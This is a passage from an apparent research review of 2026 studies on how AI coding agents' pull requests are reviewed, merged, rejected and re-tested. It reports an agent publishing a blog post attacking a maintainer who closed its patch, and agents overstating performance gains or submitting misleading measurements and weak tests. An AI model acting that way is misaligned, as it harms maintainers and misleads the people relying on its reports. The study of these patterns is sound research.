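*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) reports no recorded review of any kind on 61.4% of the 33,596 pull requests in that subset. Only AI agents reviewed another 22.7%, and a person took part in reviewing the remaining 15.9%. Later papers sometimes misreport the first figure. *Who Finishes the Job?* (Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett, 2026), for example, gives 61.4% as the share without a recorded human review, but that share is 84%.

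Duma and colleagues counted a pull request as reviewed only if it had a review comment. Their figures therefore can't rule out that someone checked the pull requests counted as unreviewed. A maintainer might have read every line and clicked "approve" without writing anything, or an operator might have tested the change on their own computer.

A recorded review doesn't prove that a person read the code. Duma and colleagues count remarks as short as "LGTM" ("looks good to me") as human review. In the repository of crewAI, a framework for building teams of AI agents, Qi and colleagues found that 220 of 283 agent pull requests had a comment from a maintainer's account stating that AI agents had written the review. For 162 of those 220, it was the only comment from anyone but the author. The record does show that most agent pull requests contain no written judgement.

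Much of this lack of human participation comes from the repositories rather than from reviewers treating agents differently. Duma and colleagues also compared 9,616 agent pull requests with 5,574 human ones from the same repositories, and found that people took part in reviewing 30.1% of the agent group and 30.8% of the human group. Their counts imply that in the repositories outside this comparison, people took part in reviewing only about 10% of agent pull requests.

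The comments differed more in content. About 26% of people's comments on agent pull requests were instructions to an AI tool, such as a request to fix a failing test, compared with under 2% on human pull requests. A person may write such an instruction after reading the pull request carefully, or may just be passing on an error message.

Khelifi and colleagues found that people intervened in a smaller share of agent pull requests than of human ones, according to *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026). The median pull request in every group had no comments on specific lines. But once a discussion starts, it may last longer for agents' code. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds on AI-generated code than on human code.

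### One reviewer or several

Raida and Hou (2026), in *Early Adoption of Agentic Coding Tools by GitHub Projects*, examined 25,264 closed pull requests from Copilot, Codex and Claude Code, opened between May and July 2025. They report that a single developer both reviewed the change and committed code to it in 78.9% of cases. They count 19,488 such cases, which is 77.1% of the full total, so they may have left some pull requests out of the percentage. Help Net Security's *Small teams are the heaviest users of AI coding agents* describes this pattern as a developer who reads the agent's code, fixes any problems and merges it.

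The safer conclusion from these data is that only one person's account appears in roughly four out of five of these pull requests. Raida and Hou's categories give every pull request at least one reviewer, but Duma and colleagues found no review on most pull requests from the same dataset. The most likely explanation is that Raida and Hou counted whoever merged or closed a pull request as its reviewer. They also counted a commit as human unless its author, committer or message contained a sign of an agent or bot, so a Codex commit that carried only the operator's name would make the operator look like someone who had edited the code.

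Many of these projects had few other people to ask for a review. Raida and Hou classified 343 of the 2,361 repositories as small, with one to five contributors. These averaged 50.2 agent pull requests each, against 5.6 in medium-sized projects and 6.7 in large ones, so small projects supplied around half of the sample or more. A few very active repositories account for much of that average, since the median repository had only one or two agent pull requests.

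Raida told Help Net Security that people merged 81.2% of the pull requests with a single reviewer and 80.3% of those with several people involved. A second person could still make a difference, despite the similar rates. Features were the most common task in the first group and bug fixes in the second, and difficult changes probably attract more people. Additional reviewers may also block some bad changes and help repair others, which would improve the code without changing the merge rate much.

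Nachuma and Zibran found that having at least one recorded review was the strongest correlate of a merge, after controlling for the agent and the size of the change. Part of this link may be automatic, because an approval counts as a review and maintainers often approve a change just before merging it. In Qi and colleagues' sample, a review or comment from another account predicted little by itself, since it appeared on 40% of merged fixes and 38% of rejected ones. But another account had approved 28% of the merged fixes and only 1% of the rejected ones.

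A similar caution applies to automated reviewers. In a sample of 3,109 pull requests, *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (2026) found a merge rate of 45.2% when only review bots had commented and 68.4% when only people had. Bots may give worse advice, but the gap could also arise because they comment on pull requests that no person ever takes up. Pull requests in the bot-only group were abandoned more often (34.9% compared with 21.6%), which fits the second explanation.

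### Review since 2025

Most of these figures describe 2025, and recorded review has become more common since then. For *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) collected the full pull request histories of repositories in LogicStar's data. In mid-2025, over half of merged agent pull requests had no human review. By early 2026, that share had fallen close to the share for human pull requests, which stayed at about 14%.

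For 40.1% of agent pull requests, the only reviewer was the operator, meaning the developer who had invoked the agent. The equivalent figure for human pull requests was 21.5%. Agarwal and colleagues found that agents' work receives more independent review than people's if the operator counts as an independent reviewer, and less if not. The operator didn't write the code, so they may notice its mistakes more easily than its author would. But they also chose the task, want it finished and may share the agent's misunderstanding of it.

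A change in the mix of agents could also have contributed to the trend. An operator can formally approve a pull request from Copilot's bot, but not one that Codex opened from the operator's own account. If bot accounts opened a growing share of agent pull requests, recorded reviews would rise even if operators read no more carefully.

Agarwal and colleagues also cite a study by Yu and colleagues that found the opposite trend: individual reviewers approved more and commented less over time. Both trends could be real if people are reviewing more of the agents' pull requests but spending less effort on each.

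### Standing and history

GitHub labels each pull request with its author's relationship to the repository. In Qi and colleagues' sample, people accepted 77% of closed fixes from owners' accounts, 51% from contributors (accounts with earlier work merged into the repository), and 6% (3 of 48) from accounts with no recognised relationship.

These figures reflect both a contributor's reputation and their authority to merge. Owners can merge their own pull requests without convincing anyone, so the 77% includes many self-merges. Copilot's and Devin's bots opened almost all the fixes from unrelated accounts (42 of the 47 with full file data). GitHub lists a bot as unrelated to a repository until one of its pull requests has been merged there. The 6% therefore mostly describes bots that were new to a project or had never had a pull request merged there, and the sample contains very few people who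 sent agent-written fixes to projects where they were strangers.

Acceptance also rose with the number of pull requests the repository had already merged from that agent. It was 37% if the repository had never received a pull request from the agent and 31% if it had received some but merged none. After one to four merges it was 51%, after five to 19 it was 58%, and after 20 or more it was 70%. The 37% figure is much higher than 6% because it includes owners who were trying an agent for the first time and could merge its work themselves.

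How often the repository had merged other agent pull requests mattered even more. For each fix, Qi and colleagues looked at the repository's other agent pull requests decided before the fix opened and calculated the share that people had merged. Acceptance of the fixes was 33% where that share was 40% or less, 57% where it was between 40% and 90%, and 84% where it was above 90%.

They then used a regression that controlled for the agent, the size of the change, its description and several other properties. Raising the earlier merge rate from 0 to 1 multiplied the odds of acceptance by 13.7 (95% confidence interval 6.3 to 30), which would turn a 30% chance of acceptance into about 85%. Once the regression included this rate, a repository's stars no longer predicted the outcome. Popular projects accepted fewer fixes, apparently because they were less willing to merge agents' work in general.

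Maintainers may learn to trust an agent whose earlier work was good. Qi and colleagues point out that the earlier merge rate may partly measure an operator's habit of merging whatever their agent produces. For example, in repositories that had merged over 91% of their other agent pull requests, including later ones, people merged 96% of Codex's fixes, and 97% of those merges had no review from another account.

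Copilot's pull requests show the same pattern, but its bot opens them, so self-merging from the operator's account can't explain it. Qi and colleagues compared 41 Copilot fixes that people merged without writing anything with 70 that were closed unmerged, also without anyone writing anything. The two groups had equally long descriptions and changes of similar size. But the merged fixes came from repositories that merged 77% of agent pull requests, compared with 45% for the unmerged fixes, and that had previously merged 13 Copilot pull requests, compared with 1.5. The merged fixes also deleted a larger share of the lines they changed, so the code may have influenced some of the decisions.

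### The same maintainers, agents and people

Self-merging is common among people too. Qi and colleagues collected pull requests from January to June 2025 in five repositories that received many from both agents and people. Almost all the agent pull requests came from Devin.

| | Agent (1,059) | Human (953) |
|---|---|---|
| Received a review or comment from another account | 89% | 95% |
| Received an approval from another account | 35% | 53% |
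| Merged, among those approved | 95% | 96% |
| Merged, among those not approved | 12% | 61% |
| Merged overall | 41% | 80% |

Approved pull requests were merged equally often whether agents or people wrote them. If Devin's had been approved as often as people's and nothing else had changed, the agents' overall merge rate would have been about 56%. Fewer approvals explain about 15 points of the 39-point gap in merge rates. The other 24 come mainly from people merging work that nobody had approved, and 88% of those merges were made by the author. Counting only merges by someone other than the author, the merge rates were 39% for agents and 35% for people.

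A person's higher merge rate can therefore come from having permission to merge rather than from writing better code. Agents that work through an operator's account can benefit from the operator's permission in the same way, which gives Codex an advantage over Devin unrelated to the models.

Two pull requests in crewAI come close to testing how the same patch fares when an agent submits it and when a developer does. Devin proposed deleting two lines that, according to its description, duplicated tool results in the text sent to a language model. An AI-written review appeared two minutes later, nobody approved the change, and Devin closed the pull request for inactivity after eight days. Four weeks later, a developer proposed deleting the same two lines. Another contributor approved the change within seven minutes, and the developer merged it seven minutes after that. The difference in outcome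 can't be due to the code, but the developer may have been able to ask for a quick review, or the problem may have become more pressing in the meantime.

### Human work inside a merged change

When a reviewer looks closely, the merged code may differ from what the agent first submitted. In *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026) read 364 merged pull requests from repositories with at least 500 stars, using AIDev data from 2025. The agent revised its change after a reviewer's feedback in 28 of them, and a reviewer added commits directly in another 28, which together make up 15.4% of the merges. Another 79.1% had no visible feedback or reviewer commits, and the evidence for the remaining 5.5% was unclear.

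The overall figure of 15.4% depends heavily on the mix of agents. Reviewers contributed to 29 of Copilot's 49 merges (59.2%) and 25 of Devin's 107 (23.4%), but to only one of Codex's 167. Excluding Codex raises the overall figure to 28%. Codex may have needed fewer corrections, but its operators could also have asked for corrections before opening the pull request, and GitHub would not have recorded those.

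Peralta and colleagues report that reviewers mostly dealt with missing tests, continuous integration configuration and the project's own conventions, and less often with the code's core functionality. An agent might therefore solve the central problem and still submit a pull request that the project can't accept without more work.

According to Qi and colleagues' summary, Watanabe and colleagues found that people merged most of Claude Code's pull requests, but revised nearly half of the merged ones first. By contrast, Peralta and colleagues found no reviewer involvement in any of their eight merged Claude Code pull requests. If reviewers were involved in 45% of such merges, the chance of finding none in eight would be less than 1%, so the two studies probably measured different things. For example, an operator who corrects a pull request opened from their own account revises it without acting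 as a reviewer.

Agents can also do most of the revising. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues counted the commits added between first submission and merge in agent pull requests that repaired earlier merged changes. Agents wrote an average of 87.4% of these commits. But who wrote the commits is weak evidence of who found the problems, since an agent may write all the corrections after a maintainer has explained exactly what to change.

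In all these cases, the merged pull request counts fully toward the agent's merge rate. Suppose Copilot submits a working fix without tests, and a reviewer writes the tests and merges the result. Copilot's merge rate rises as much as if Copilot had written the tests itself. If a developer of coding models then assigned a reward of 1 to Copilot's original submission, training would make the agent's steps more probable, including the decision to leave out the tests. The commits in this pull request can show which work was the reviewer's, but commits can't show what an operator contributed by correcting the agent before the pull request opened.

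## Why are agent pull requests rejected?

A developer who used merges as a training reward would treat every pull request closed without merging as bad code. GitHub doesn't record why a pull request was rejected, so researchers have looked for reasons in the comments, commits and test results of rejected agent pull requests. They all use AIDev data from 2025 and count any pull request closed without merging as rejected, even if the agent's operator withdrew it or a program closed it automatically.

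### What researchers found in the threads

Ehsani and colleagues sampled 600 rejected pull requests from the AIDev subset of popular repositories, spread across its five agents. Two of the researchers each labelled the first 100 with a main reason for rejection, then split the other 500 between them. Thirty-eight pull requests were no longer on GitHub, which left 562. Of these, 228 were closed before any person had meaningfully engaged with them. Another 142 were labelled as duplicating work in a different pull request, 99 as failing automated builds or tests, and only 34 as incorrect or incomplete implementations.

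*Why Are AI Agent-Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?* (Alam, Mondal and Roy, 2026) covers only bug fixes. It classifies the reasons for rejection in 326 of the 2,113 bug-fix pull requests that were closed without being merged in the same AIDev subset. The most common reason, at 22.1%, was that another pull request had already solved the problem. Failing tests accounted for 18.1%, and incorrect or incomplete fixes for 15.3%.

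Abujadallah, Arabat and Sayagh (2026), in *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests*, examined 306 rejected fixes from Copilot, Devin, Cursor and Claude Code, and found no clear reason for rejection in 151 of them. They left out Codex because its label in the dataset doesn't show how much of a fix the agent contributed. They report that 1,497 of the four agents' 3,225 closed fixes (46.41%) were rejected. Including the 543 fixes still open in Alam and colleagues' counts for the same agents would lower the rate to 39.7%. Adding Codex lowers the rate for closed fixes to 28.6%, because only 616 of its 4,155 closed fixes were not merged.

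Peralta and colleagues read 353 rejected pull requests of all kinds, as well as merged ones, and Qi and colleagues classified all 480 rejected pull requests in their set of performance fixes. The table groups the five sets of categories as closely as their definitions allow. In the table, Ehsani and colleagues' percentages are shares of the 562 pull requests they could read.

| Study | Rejections coded | Faulty or failing code | Replaced or no longer needed | Inactive or not fully reviewed | No reason found | Other |
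|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ehsani and colleagues | 562, all tasks | 24% | 25% | 41% | – | 10% |
| Alam and colleagues | 326, bug fixes | 39% | 30% | 19% | 4% | 8% |
| Abujadallah and colleagues | 306, bug fixes without Codex | 17% | 7% | 17% | 49% | 9% |
| Peralta and colleagues | 353, all tasks | 36% | 31%, including inactive | – | 33% | – |
| Qi and colleagues | 480, performance fixes | 14% | 5% | 9% | 61% | 11% |

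The studies differ most in the share of rejections they leave unexplained. Abujadallah and colleagues found no reason for 49% of rejected fixes, compared with only 4% for Alam and colleagues, although both sampled from largely the same pull requests. Alam and colleagues followed links from each pull request to the issue it addressed and checked whether another merged pull request had resolved that issue. Coders who relied mainly on the discussion would have missed many cases where one had. Alam and colleagues also had separate categories for pull requests that nobody reviewed (4.6%) and for reviews that stopped partway (5.5%). These categories describe what happened but not why, as does Ehsani and colleagues' category for abandoned pull requests.

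Abujadallah and colleagues may have found fewer failing tests because they left out Codex. In Alam and colleagues' breakdown by agent, 50 of the 59 test failures came from Codex. The breakdown contains errors, though, since some of its rows don't match the totals. It also lists only 50 rejections from Devin, while a random sample would have contained about 104.

Coders can also disagree about individual cases. Researchers measure their agreement with Cohen's kappa,

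κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e),

where p_o is the share of cases on which two coders agreed and p_e is the share on which they would have agreed by chance. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance. Abujadallah and colleagues' coders agreed on 213 of 306 cases, or 70%. Their κ of 0.605 implies that chance alone would have produced about 23%. A third author settled the other 93 cases. Alam and colleagues reached a κ of 0.82 and Peralta and colleagues about 0.90, though Peralta and colleagues used only three broad categories, which makes agreement easier. A high κ means that the coders applied the same rules, but they could still have misread why someone closed a pull request.

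Some categories include both faults in the code and events outside it. As an example of a failing build, Ehsani and colleagues quote a maintainer who told Copilot to fix its merge conflicts or close the pull request. A merge conflict arises when another change to the same lines is merged first, so it can affect code that was correct when the agent submitted it.

Pull requests rejected as duplicates can contain code that the project accepted. One of Ehsani and colleagues' examples was closed because another pull request combined several related changes, so the agent's work may have entered the project through that one. In 26 of Abujadallah and colleagues' cases, the agent had crashed, become unreachable, produced faulty output or reached a usage limit. Some of these pull requests contained no code.

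### Silent and automatic closures

Of the 480 rejected performance fixes that Qi and colleagues examined, 37% closed within 24 hours without any text from a person. In one of them, Copilot had changed 57 lines of code so that an app's lyrics screen would show stored lyrics while fresh ones loaded. The pull request closed 17 hours later with no review or comment. The maintainer might have found a bug, disliked the approach or not wanted an agent's work, but the thread contains no evidence favoring any of these explanations.

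About half of Codex's rejections were fast and silent in this way. Codex usually works through the operator's account, so many of these closures may be operators discarding their own attempts. An operator who ran the change and saw it fail has a good reason to close the pull request but nobody to explain it to. A silent rejection therefore isn't evidence that the code was sound. When Qi and colleagues re-ran 23 rejected fixes, only six showed the claimed improvement.

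The most common reasons found in the threads that contained one were inactivity (9% of all 480 rejections), a regression or incorrect code (8%), a rejected design (6%) and doubt about the benefit (6%). A few threads contain evidence that a model's developer would want. In a project that adds graphics effects to the game Skyrim, Copilot stored the results of some lookups to avoid repeating them. A reviewer asked how much this saved in practice, and Copilot replied that the gains were much smaller than it had first described. The pull request closed four hours after it opened. Only 13 of the 480 rejections include a request for a measurement.

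Devin closes its own pull requests after seven days without activity. This rule accounts for 37 of its 101 rejections in Qi and colleagues' sample, and in 26 of those 37, no person wrote anything. In one, Devin had changed how Cal.com's availability page loads its data. Nobody commented, and almost nine days after opening the pull request, Devin posted an inactivity notice and closed it one second later.

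Copilot's neglected pull requests seem more likely than Devin's to stay open. Alam and colleagues found that 22% of Copilot's fixes were still open, compared with 3% of Devin's. A merge rate based on closed pull requests therefore counts neglected Devin pull requests as failures but often leaves out neglected Copilot ones. Without the 37 automatic closures, Devin's acceptance rate for performance fixes would rise from 30% to 41%, still below Copilot's 50%.

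### Rejection as a label for bad code

Peralta and colleagues sorted 353 rejections into three categories that help estimate how often "bad code" would be the wrong label. They classed 126 (35.7%) as agent failures because checks or tests had failed or a reviewer had written that the change didn't work. Another 110 (31.2%) had workflow causes, such as duplication, inactivity or submission to the wrong place. The remaining 117 (33.1%) had no visible reason.

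If a developer labels all 353 rejected pull requests as bad code, the public evidence on GitHub supports 126 of the labels, points to a different reason for 110, and is not enough to check the other 117. At least 31% of the labels therefore misstate why the pull request closed, and the share could be as high as 64% if none of the unexplained rejections was due to bad code. If the unexplained rejections resemble the explained ones, the share is about 47% (110 of 236). The 31% figure has a sampling error of roughly five percentage points either way.

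Code in a pull request rejected for a workflow reason may still have been bad. A maintainer may replace a change because it was poor, and a pull request may become inactive because reviewers could see how much repair it needed. But if two agents submit equally good fixes for the same bug and the maintainer merges one, training on merge outcomes would penalise the other agent for a correct fix.

Labeling every rejection as a coding failure would also exaggerate Devin's failures more than Codex's. Workflow causes explain 45% of Devin's rejections in the sample but only 17% of Codex's, while clear agent failures explain 24% of Devin's and 48% of Codex's.

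The true share of unexplained rejections may be above a third, because Peralta and colleagues removed pull requests that only bots had reviewed before sampling, including 654 of the 4,274 rejected ones. If none of those 654 had a recorded reason, the unexplained share would be about 43%. Some were probably closed for inactivity, though, which would count as a workflow cause.

### Rules about AI contributions

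A maintainer can also refuse a pull request because an agent wrote it, without judging the code. None of the five studies has a category for this. The closest is Ehsani and colleagues' group of four rejections over licensing, for example because nobody had signed the agreement that lets a project use contributed code. A rejection under an unstated rule against AI would probably appear in these studies as unexplained.

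Written rules have become easier to find since then. *The Generative AI Policy Landscape in Open Source* (2026), a directory by the software industry analyst firm RedMonk, covered 70 organisations in early March 2026 and later grew to 86, partly because readers pointed out policies it had missed. RedMonk sorts the policies by whether they allow AI contributions, ban them or leave the question open, and by whether the concern is quality, copyright or ethics. A project that bans AI code over copyright will reject a patch even if the code is correct.

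Projects have different rules about which pull requests they accept. Danjou's *GitHub Is Thinking About Killing Pull Requests* reports that tldraw, a drawing tool, stopped accepting pull requests from outsiders, whether or not they used AI. Ghostty, a terminal program, bans people who submit bad AI-generated code but doesn't refuse AI code in general. Matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts, reserves certain issues for human contributors, and a maintainer closed an agent's performance patch for this reason. The agent then published a blog post attacking the maintainer. Only Ghostty's rule depends on the quality of the code, so a model's developer could learn much about that quality only from a rejection under Ghostty's rule.

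Other projects accept AI-assisted work if contributors disclose it. *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop* (Hora and Robbes, 2026) describes such policies as a response to generative AI, which has made code easier to produce and increased the number of contributions. In a survey by the CNCF (2026), a foundation for cloud software projects, over half of respondents wanted contributors to disclose AI assistance in every case, and another 20% in specific cases. The Linux kernel project asks contributors to add an "Assisted-by:" line to the commit message, naming the tool and model. Projects can't easily enforce these rules, because an operator can leave the line out. A ban therefore mostly affects people who disclose that they used an agent, while projects treat undisclosed agent code like human code.

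On 14 February 2026, GitHub also added settings that let a project turn pull requests off or accept them only from collaborators, the people to whom the project has given access. These settings can change merge rates without any change in the agents. For example, if a project merges 51 of 60 agent pull requests from collaborators and 4 of 40 from strangers, its overall merge rate is 55%. If it then accepts pull requests only from collaborators, the rate rises to 85%, because GitHub has no record of the pull requests that strangers would have opened.

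### The burden on maintainers

Maintainers defend such limits by pointing to the work of reviewing pull requests. Danjou argues that a pull request used to be evidence of effort, since its author had to understand the project well enough to write the code. Now someone can paste an issue into an AI tool and submit a plausible patch within a minute, but the maintainer still has to read it. Danjou objects to unsolicited changes from people who don't understand the code and won't maintain it. He doesn't object to people using agents on their own projects, where they review the code and live with the results.

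Rejecting an agent's fix takes about as much visible effort as accepting one. Abujadallah and colleagues found a median of one to 4.5 comments on rejected fixes, depending on the reason for rejection, compared with two on merged fixes. Rejected fixes changed a median of 81 to 293 lines, again depending on the reason, excluding cases where the agent itself had failed. The open source developer Lucy Liu told Information Age that "AI has made our job harder" (*The Australians fighting AI slop in open source code*).

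The Linux Foundation's *New LF Research Survey Shows Generative AI Cuts Open Source Coding Time*, published on 20 October 2026, reports on a survey of 234 open source contributors and maintainers. Among the maintainers, 59% had seen contributions grow since generative AI arrived. Maintainers estimated that low-quality AI work, often called "AI slop", made up 25% of incoming pull requests overall and 31% in projects with more than 50 contributors. Carter's *Navigating Open Source Software Development in the Generative AI Era* reports that 64% of maintainers in these large projects said AI-assisted contributions had lengthened reviews, and that burnout had replaced code quality as their main concern.

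These are estimates from memory, not counts of pull requests. The Linux Foundation issued an open invitation to take part and offered participants a discount on its training courses, so the sample may overrepresent people with strong views or close ties to the foundation. The results for large projects come from only some of the 234.

Contributors described their own habits more favourably. Help Net Security's *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects* reports that six in ten said they check AI-generated code line by line and test it fully before submitting, and that about one in five never disclose using AI. Both groups could be right, because one careless person with an agent can submit more pull requests than many careful contributors, and is probably less likely to answer a survey about open source.

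Most projects had no formal policy on AI-assisted contributions. Carter reports that 35% permitted them and 10% banned them, while 23% were planning a policy and 32% were not. Maintainers without written rules mostly read the code or rely on knowing the contributor. About a quarter have no specific check for AI-assisted work, according to Help Net Security. If a maintainer trusts known contributors and closes pull requests from everyone else, a stranger's patch will be rejected regardless of its quality.

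Danjou quotes Xavier Portilla Edo, who helps maintain the AI framework Genkit, as saying that only one in ten AI-generated pull requests is legitimate. The AIDev subset's merge rate is far higher, at 71.5%, but it includes many self-merges. Portilla Edo's estimate is closer to the 6% that Qi and colleagues found for accounts with no recognised relationship to the repository.

### How curl's experience changed

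Complaints about AI contributions can also become outdated. In 2025, Daniel Stenberg, who leads the data-transfer tool curl, said AI slop was overwhelming the project. He meant reports of security flaws rather than pull requests, but both require a maintainer to check a plausible claim from a stranger. Danjou writes that fewer than 5% of the reports to curl's bug bounty, which paid for confirmed flaws, turned out to be real. Seven reports once arrived in sixteen hours. Stenberg ended the programme after seven years and more than $100,000 in payments.

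By April 2026, Stenberg said that curl had "stopped getting AI slop security reports", according to Help Net Security. Instead, the project was receiving a growing number of very good reports, almost all produced with the help of AI. Better models probably contributed. Ending the payments may also have driven away people who submitted guesses in the hope of a reward, which would raise the average quality even without better tools. A project that still closed AI-assisted reports unread because of its experience in 2025 would now be rejecting many that it needed.

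## Does a merge show that the change works?

A merge records that someone accepted a change. To find out whether merged changes work, researchers have run the code, scanned it for defects and tracked it for months after the merge. Running the code is the most direct test, and Qi and colleagues did this for some of the performance fixes in their September 2026 study. Performance fixes are well suited to this test because anyone with the old and new versions can time both.

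### Re-running 30 merged fixes

Of the 625 merged fixes in the sample, 216 changed at least one test file, and Qi and colleagues picked 30 of these by judgement. They required that a small program could run the relevant code on its own, without a network, database, graphics processor or user interface. They also required that the project build with the tools they had, which ruled out Android apps, C# projects and very large builds. The final set had 11 fixes in Java, 7 in Python, 6 in TypeScript, 4 in Go and 2 in Rust.

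They built the code from just before and just after each fix, then ran the same operation on both versions at three workload sizes. The smallest was the size in the pull request's test, and the next was 10 to 100 times larger. The largest matched the pull request's claim, or was the most the old version could handle in a few seconds. Each version ran 12 times at each size, alternating with the other so that a temporary slowdown of the machine would affect both.

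The verdict came from the largest workload. A fix "delivers" if it meets all of these conditions:

- The median cost per operation is at least 5% lower than before.
- A Mann–Whitney test, which checks whether one set of measurements tends to be higher than another, gives p < 0.05.
- Cliff's δ is at least 0.147 in size. This is the share of old–new pairs of runs in which the old version cost more, minus the share in which the new one did.
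- If the pull request claimed a number, the 95% confidence interval for the measured improvement reaches it.

With 12 runs of each version, a significant result already requires a δ of nearly 0.5, so the third condition makes little difference. A fix that meets every condition except the last achieves less than claimed.

Eighteen of the 30 fixes achieved the gains they claimed, and three fell short. Of the other nine, six improved performance by less than 5%, if at all, and three made the code slower. The median fix improved performance by a factor of 1.8. The ten fixes that claimed a gain of a specific size did worse. Four achieved it, three fell short, and three showed no gain or a loss.

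These shares don't apply to merged fixes in general. Qi and colleagues warn that their selection favoured small, self-contained changes, whose gains disappear easily if the compiler already makes the same improvement. The general failure rate may therefore be lower than nine in 30.

Some results also depended on the workload. Eight fixes were slower than the old code at one of the three sizes, and five of the 18 that delivered an improvement did so only at the larger sizes. For example, a fix to the Java library java-util replaced a one-by-one search through a map's keys with a binary search, which repeatedly halves the range it checks. The new code was 9% slower with the four keys in the pull request's test and 4.8 times faster with 600. Whether that counts as an improvement depends on how many keys people usually store.

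### Changed behaviour and weak tests

The java-util fix also introduced an error. Binary search works only if the keys are in the expected order, and the new code missed a key that had been inserted in descending order. The project later corrected the error.

Qi and colleagues looked for such side effects by generating tests for every changed line and comparing the outputs of the two versions. The outputs differed in 24 of the 30 fixes. In ten of these, the difference was intended or harmless, such as a parser that now reports an error where it used to hang. The other 14 fixes changed the program's behaviour in ways their descriptions didn't mention. In ten of those, the merged code failed or gave a different result on inputs the function was supposed to handle.

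One pull request changed a rate limiter, which blocks clients that send too many requests. The merged version lets a blocked client through when more than 1,024 clients are active. Another gave the numerical library numbagg a faster formula for covariance, a measure of how two quantities vary together. The formula's relative error reaches 13% when the data values are around one million, probably because it subtracts two large, nearly equal numbers, which leaves rounding errors that are large relative to the difference.

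Of the 30 fixes, 18 passed the speed test. A fix can pass that test and still break something, so at most 18 worked as described. Fourteen of the 30 included unmentioned changes, so between 4 and 16 passed the test without such a change.

The tests that came with the fixes did little to reveal either problem. In 17 of the 28 cases where they ran on the old code, they passed there too. This is reasonable for a test of ordinary behaviour, since a speed-up shouldn't change the program's results, but a test that passes with or without the fix can't show that the fix made anything faster. Only two of the 30 fixes had tests that failed on the old code for a performance reason. In four cases, the tests failed on the merged version.

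Even a test that measures time may not show whether a change made the code faster or slower. In a pull request to the build tool rsbuild, Copilot added a test that allowed 100 milliseconds for a task that the old code finished in about 41 microseconds. The test would fail only if the code became more than 2,000 times slower.

Fixes with higher test coverage, the share of changed lines that the tests run, weren't more successful either. In ten fixes, the pull request's own tests ran every changed line that mattered for performance. Eight of those ten failed to deliver in full, compared with four of the other 20. Qi and colleagues attribute this to the size of the fixes, because most of the fully covered ones were tweaks of one to five lines with little to gain.

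### A cache that never fills

A merged change can fail without any visible symptom, as the Codex fix to wavesurfer.js did. The library's owner merged it after four minutes. The fix added a field to hold the audio that later drawings are compared with, but the code never sets it. The comparison therefore fails every time, and the program recalculates the spectrogram's frequencies whenever it draws decoded audio.

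The picture is still correct because the recalculation gives the correct frequencies, so a test that checked only the picture would pass. The fault would have been revealed by a test that zoomed twice and counted the calculations, or by a search of the code for a line that fills the new field.

### Why the rejected fixes aren't a fair comparison

Qi and colleagues also re-ran rejected fixes in a smaller pilot. From those whose pull requests reported a measurement, they drew 30 at random, balanced by programming language. Seven wouldn't run because they needed a live database or a very large Rust build. An AI agent based on Claude Opus tested the other 23 without access to the outcomes of the pull requests. It ran each version three times on a single workload, which it had to construct itself for 16 of the fixes.

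The pilot used a different rule for success. If r_c is the claimed speed-up and r_m the measured one, the claim counts as reproduced when

r_m − 1 ≥ ½ (r_c − 1).

A fix that was claimed to double the code's speed had to make it at least 1.5 times as fast. If the claim gave no number, the fix had to make the code at least 1.2 times as fast.

Six of the 23 claims reproduced, four reproduced partly, and 13 failed. Of the 13 failures, six made the code slower, five changed nothing measurable, one crashed, and one didn't contain the change it described. In an add-on for the 3D program Blender, a new cache made one benchmark 57 times slower. The "before" and "after" measurements in that pull request had both come from the same branch.

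Of the merged fixes, 60% delivered, while 26% of the rejected claims reproduced. This gap would be statistically significant under a standard test, but it doesn't show that maintainers recognise fixes that work, because the two groups differ in much more than the maintainers' decisions.

| | Merged fixes | Rejected fixes |
|---|---|---|
| Selected for | A changed test and ease of running | A measurement in the pull request |
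| Method of selection | Judgement | Random, by language |
| Workload | Three sizes, verdict at the largest | One, usually built by the testing agent |
| Runs of each version | 12 at each size | 3 |
| Success if a number was claimed | Confidence interval reaches the full claim | Half the claimed gain |
| Success if no number was claimed | Significant gain of at least 5% | 1.2 times as fast |
| Succeeded / partly / failed | 18 / 3 / 9 | 6 / 4 / 13 |

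The rule for rejected fixes is easier to satisfy than the rule for merged ones when the pull request includes a numerical claim, and harder when it doesn't. A fix with a claimed doubling of speed and an actual speedup of 1.6 times would succeed under the rule for rejected fixes but probably fall short under the rule for merged ones. A fix with no numerical claim and a reliable speedup of 1.1 times would succeed if merged but only partly succeed if rejected. Twenty of the 30 merged fixes had no numerical claim, so the easier rule applied to most of them. Qi and colleagues therefore draw no conclusion from the gap and propose testing random samples of both groups under the stricter protocol.

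### What static analysis can establish

Static analysis inspects source code without running it, so it is practical for far more changes. In *Beyond Bug Fixes*, Cynthia, Muttakin and Roy (2026) used the static analyzer SonarQube on 1,210 merged Python bug fixes from the AIDev subset of popular repositories. They scanned the code before and after each merge with the same settings and counted the new issues.

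SonarQube reported new issues in 190 of the fixes, or 16%. It classed 1,059 of the 1,190 issues as "code smells", patterns that make code harder to maintain, such as repeated text or an overcomplicated function. Another 83 were security hotspots, which are sensitive code that a person should check rather than confirmed weaknesses. The remaining 48 were classed as bugs, and 41 of those received the tool's highest severity rating.

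The most common type of bug, with 23 cases, was a function call with the wrong number of arguments. Python normally raises an error when it reaches such a call, so these were probably real bugs that were merged.

A few pull requests can account for most of the new issues. Of the 331 new issues in Cursor's fixes, 233 came from a single pull request. When Cynthia and colleagues divided the issues by the number of changed lines, they found no statistically significant difference between the agents.

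A clean scan of the other 84% doesn't show that those fixes worked, because SonarQube has no information about the bug each pull request was supposed to fix. The binary search in java-util is valid code and fails only because the keys aren't in the order it needs. A fix that SonarQube flags for repeating a piece of text can still solve the problem.

The 16% also doesn't show whether agents do worse than people, because Cynthia and colleagues had no matching set of human fixes. They counted the issues that appeared but not the ones the fixes removed, so the code may have become cleaner overall.

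### Fixes that follow a merge

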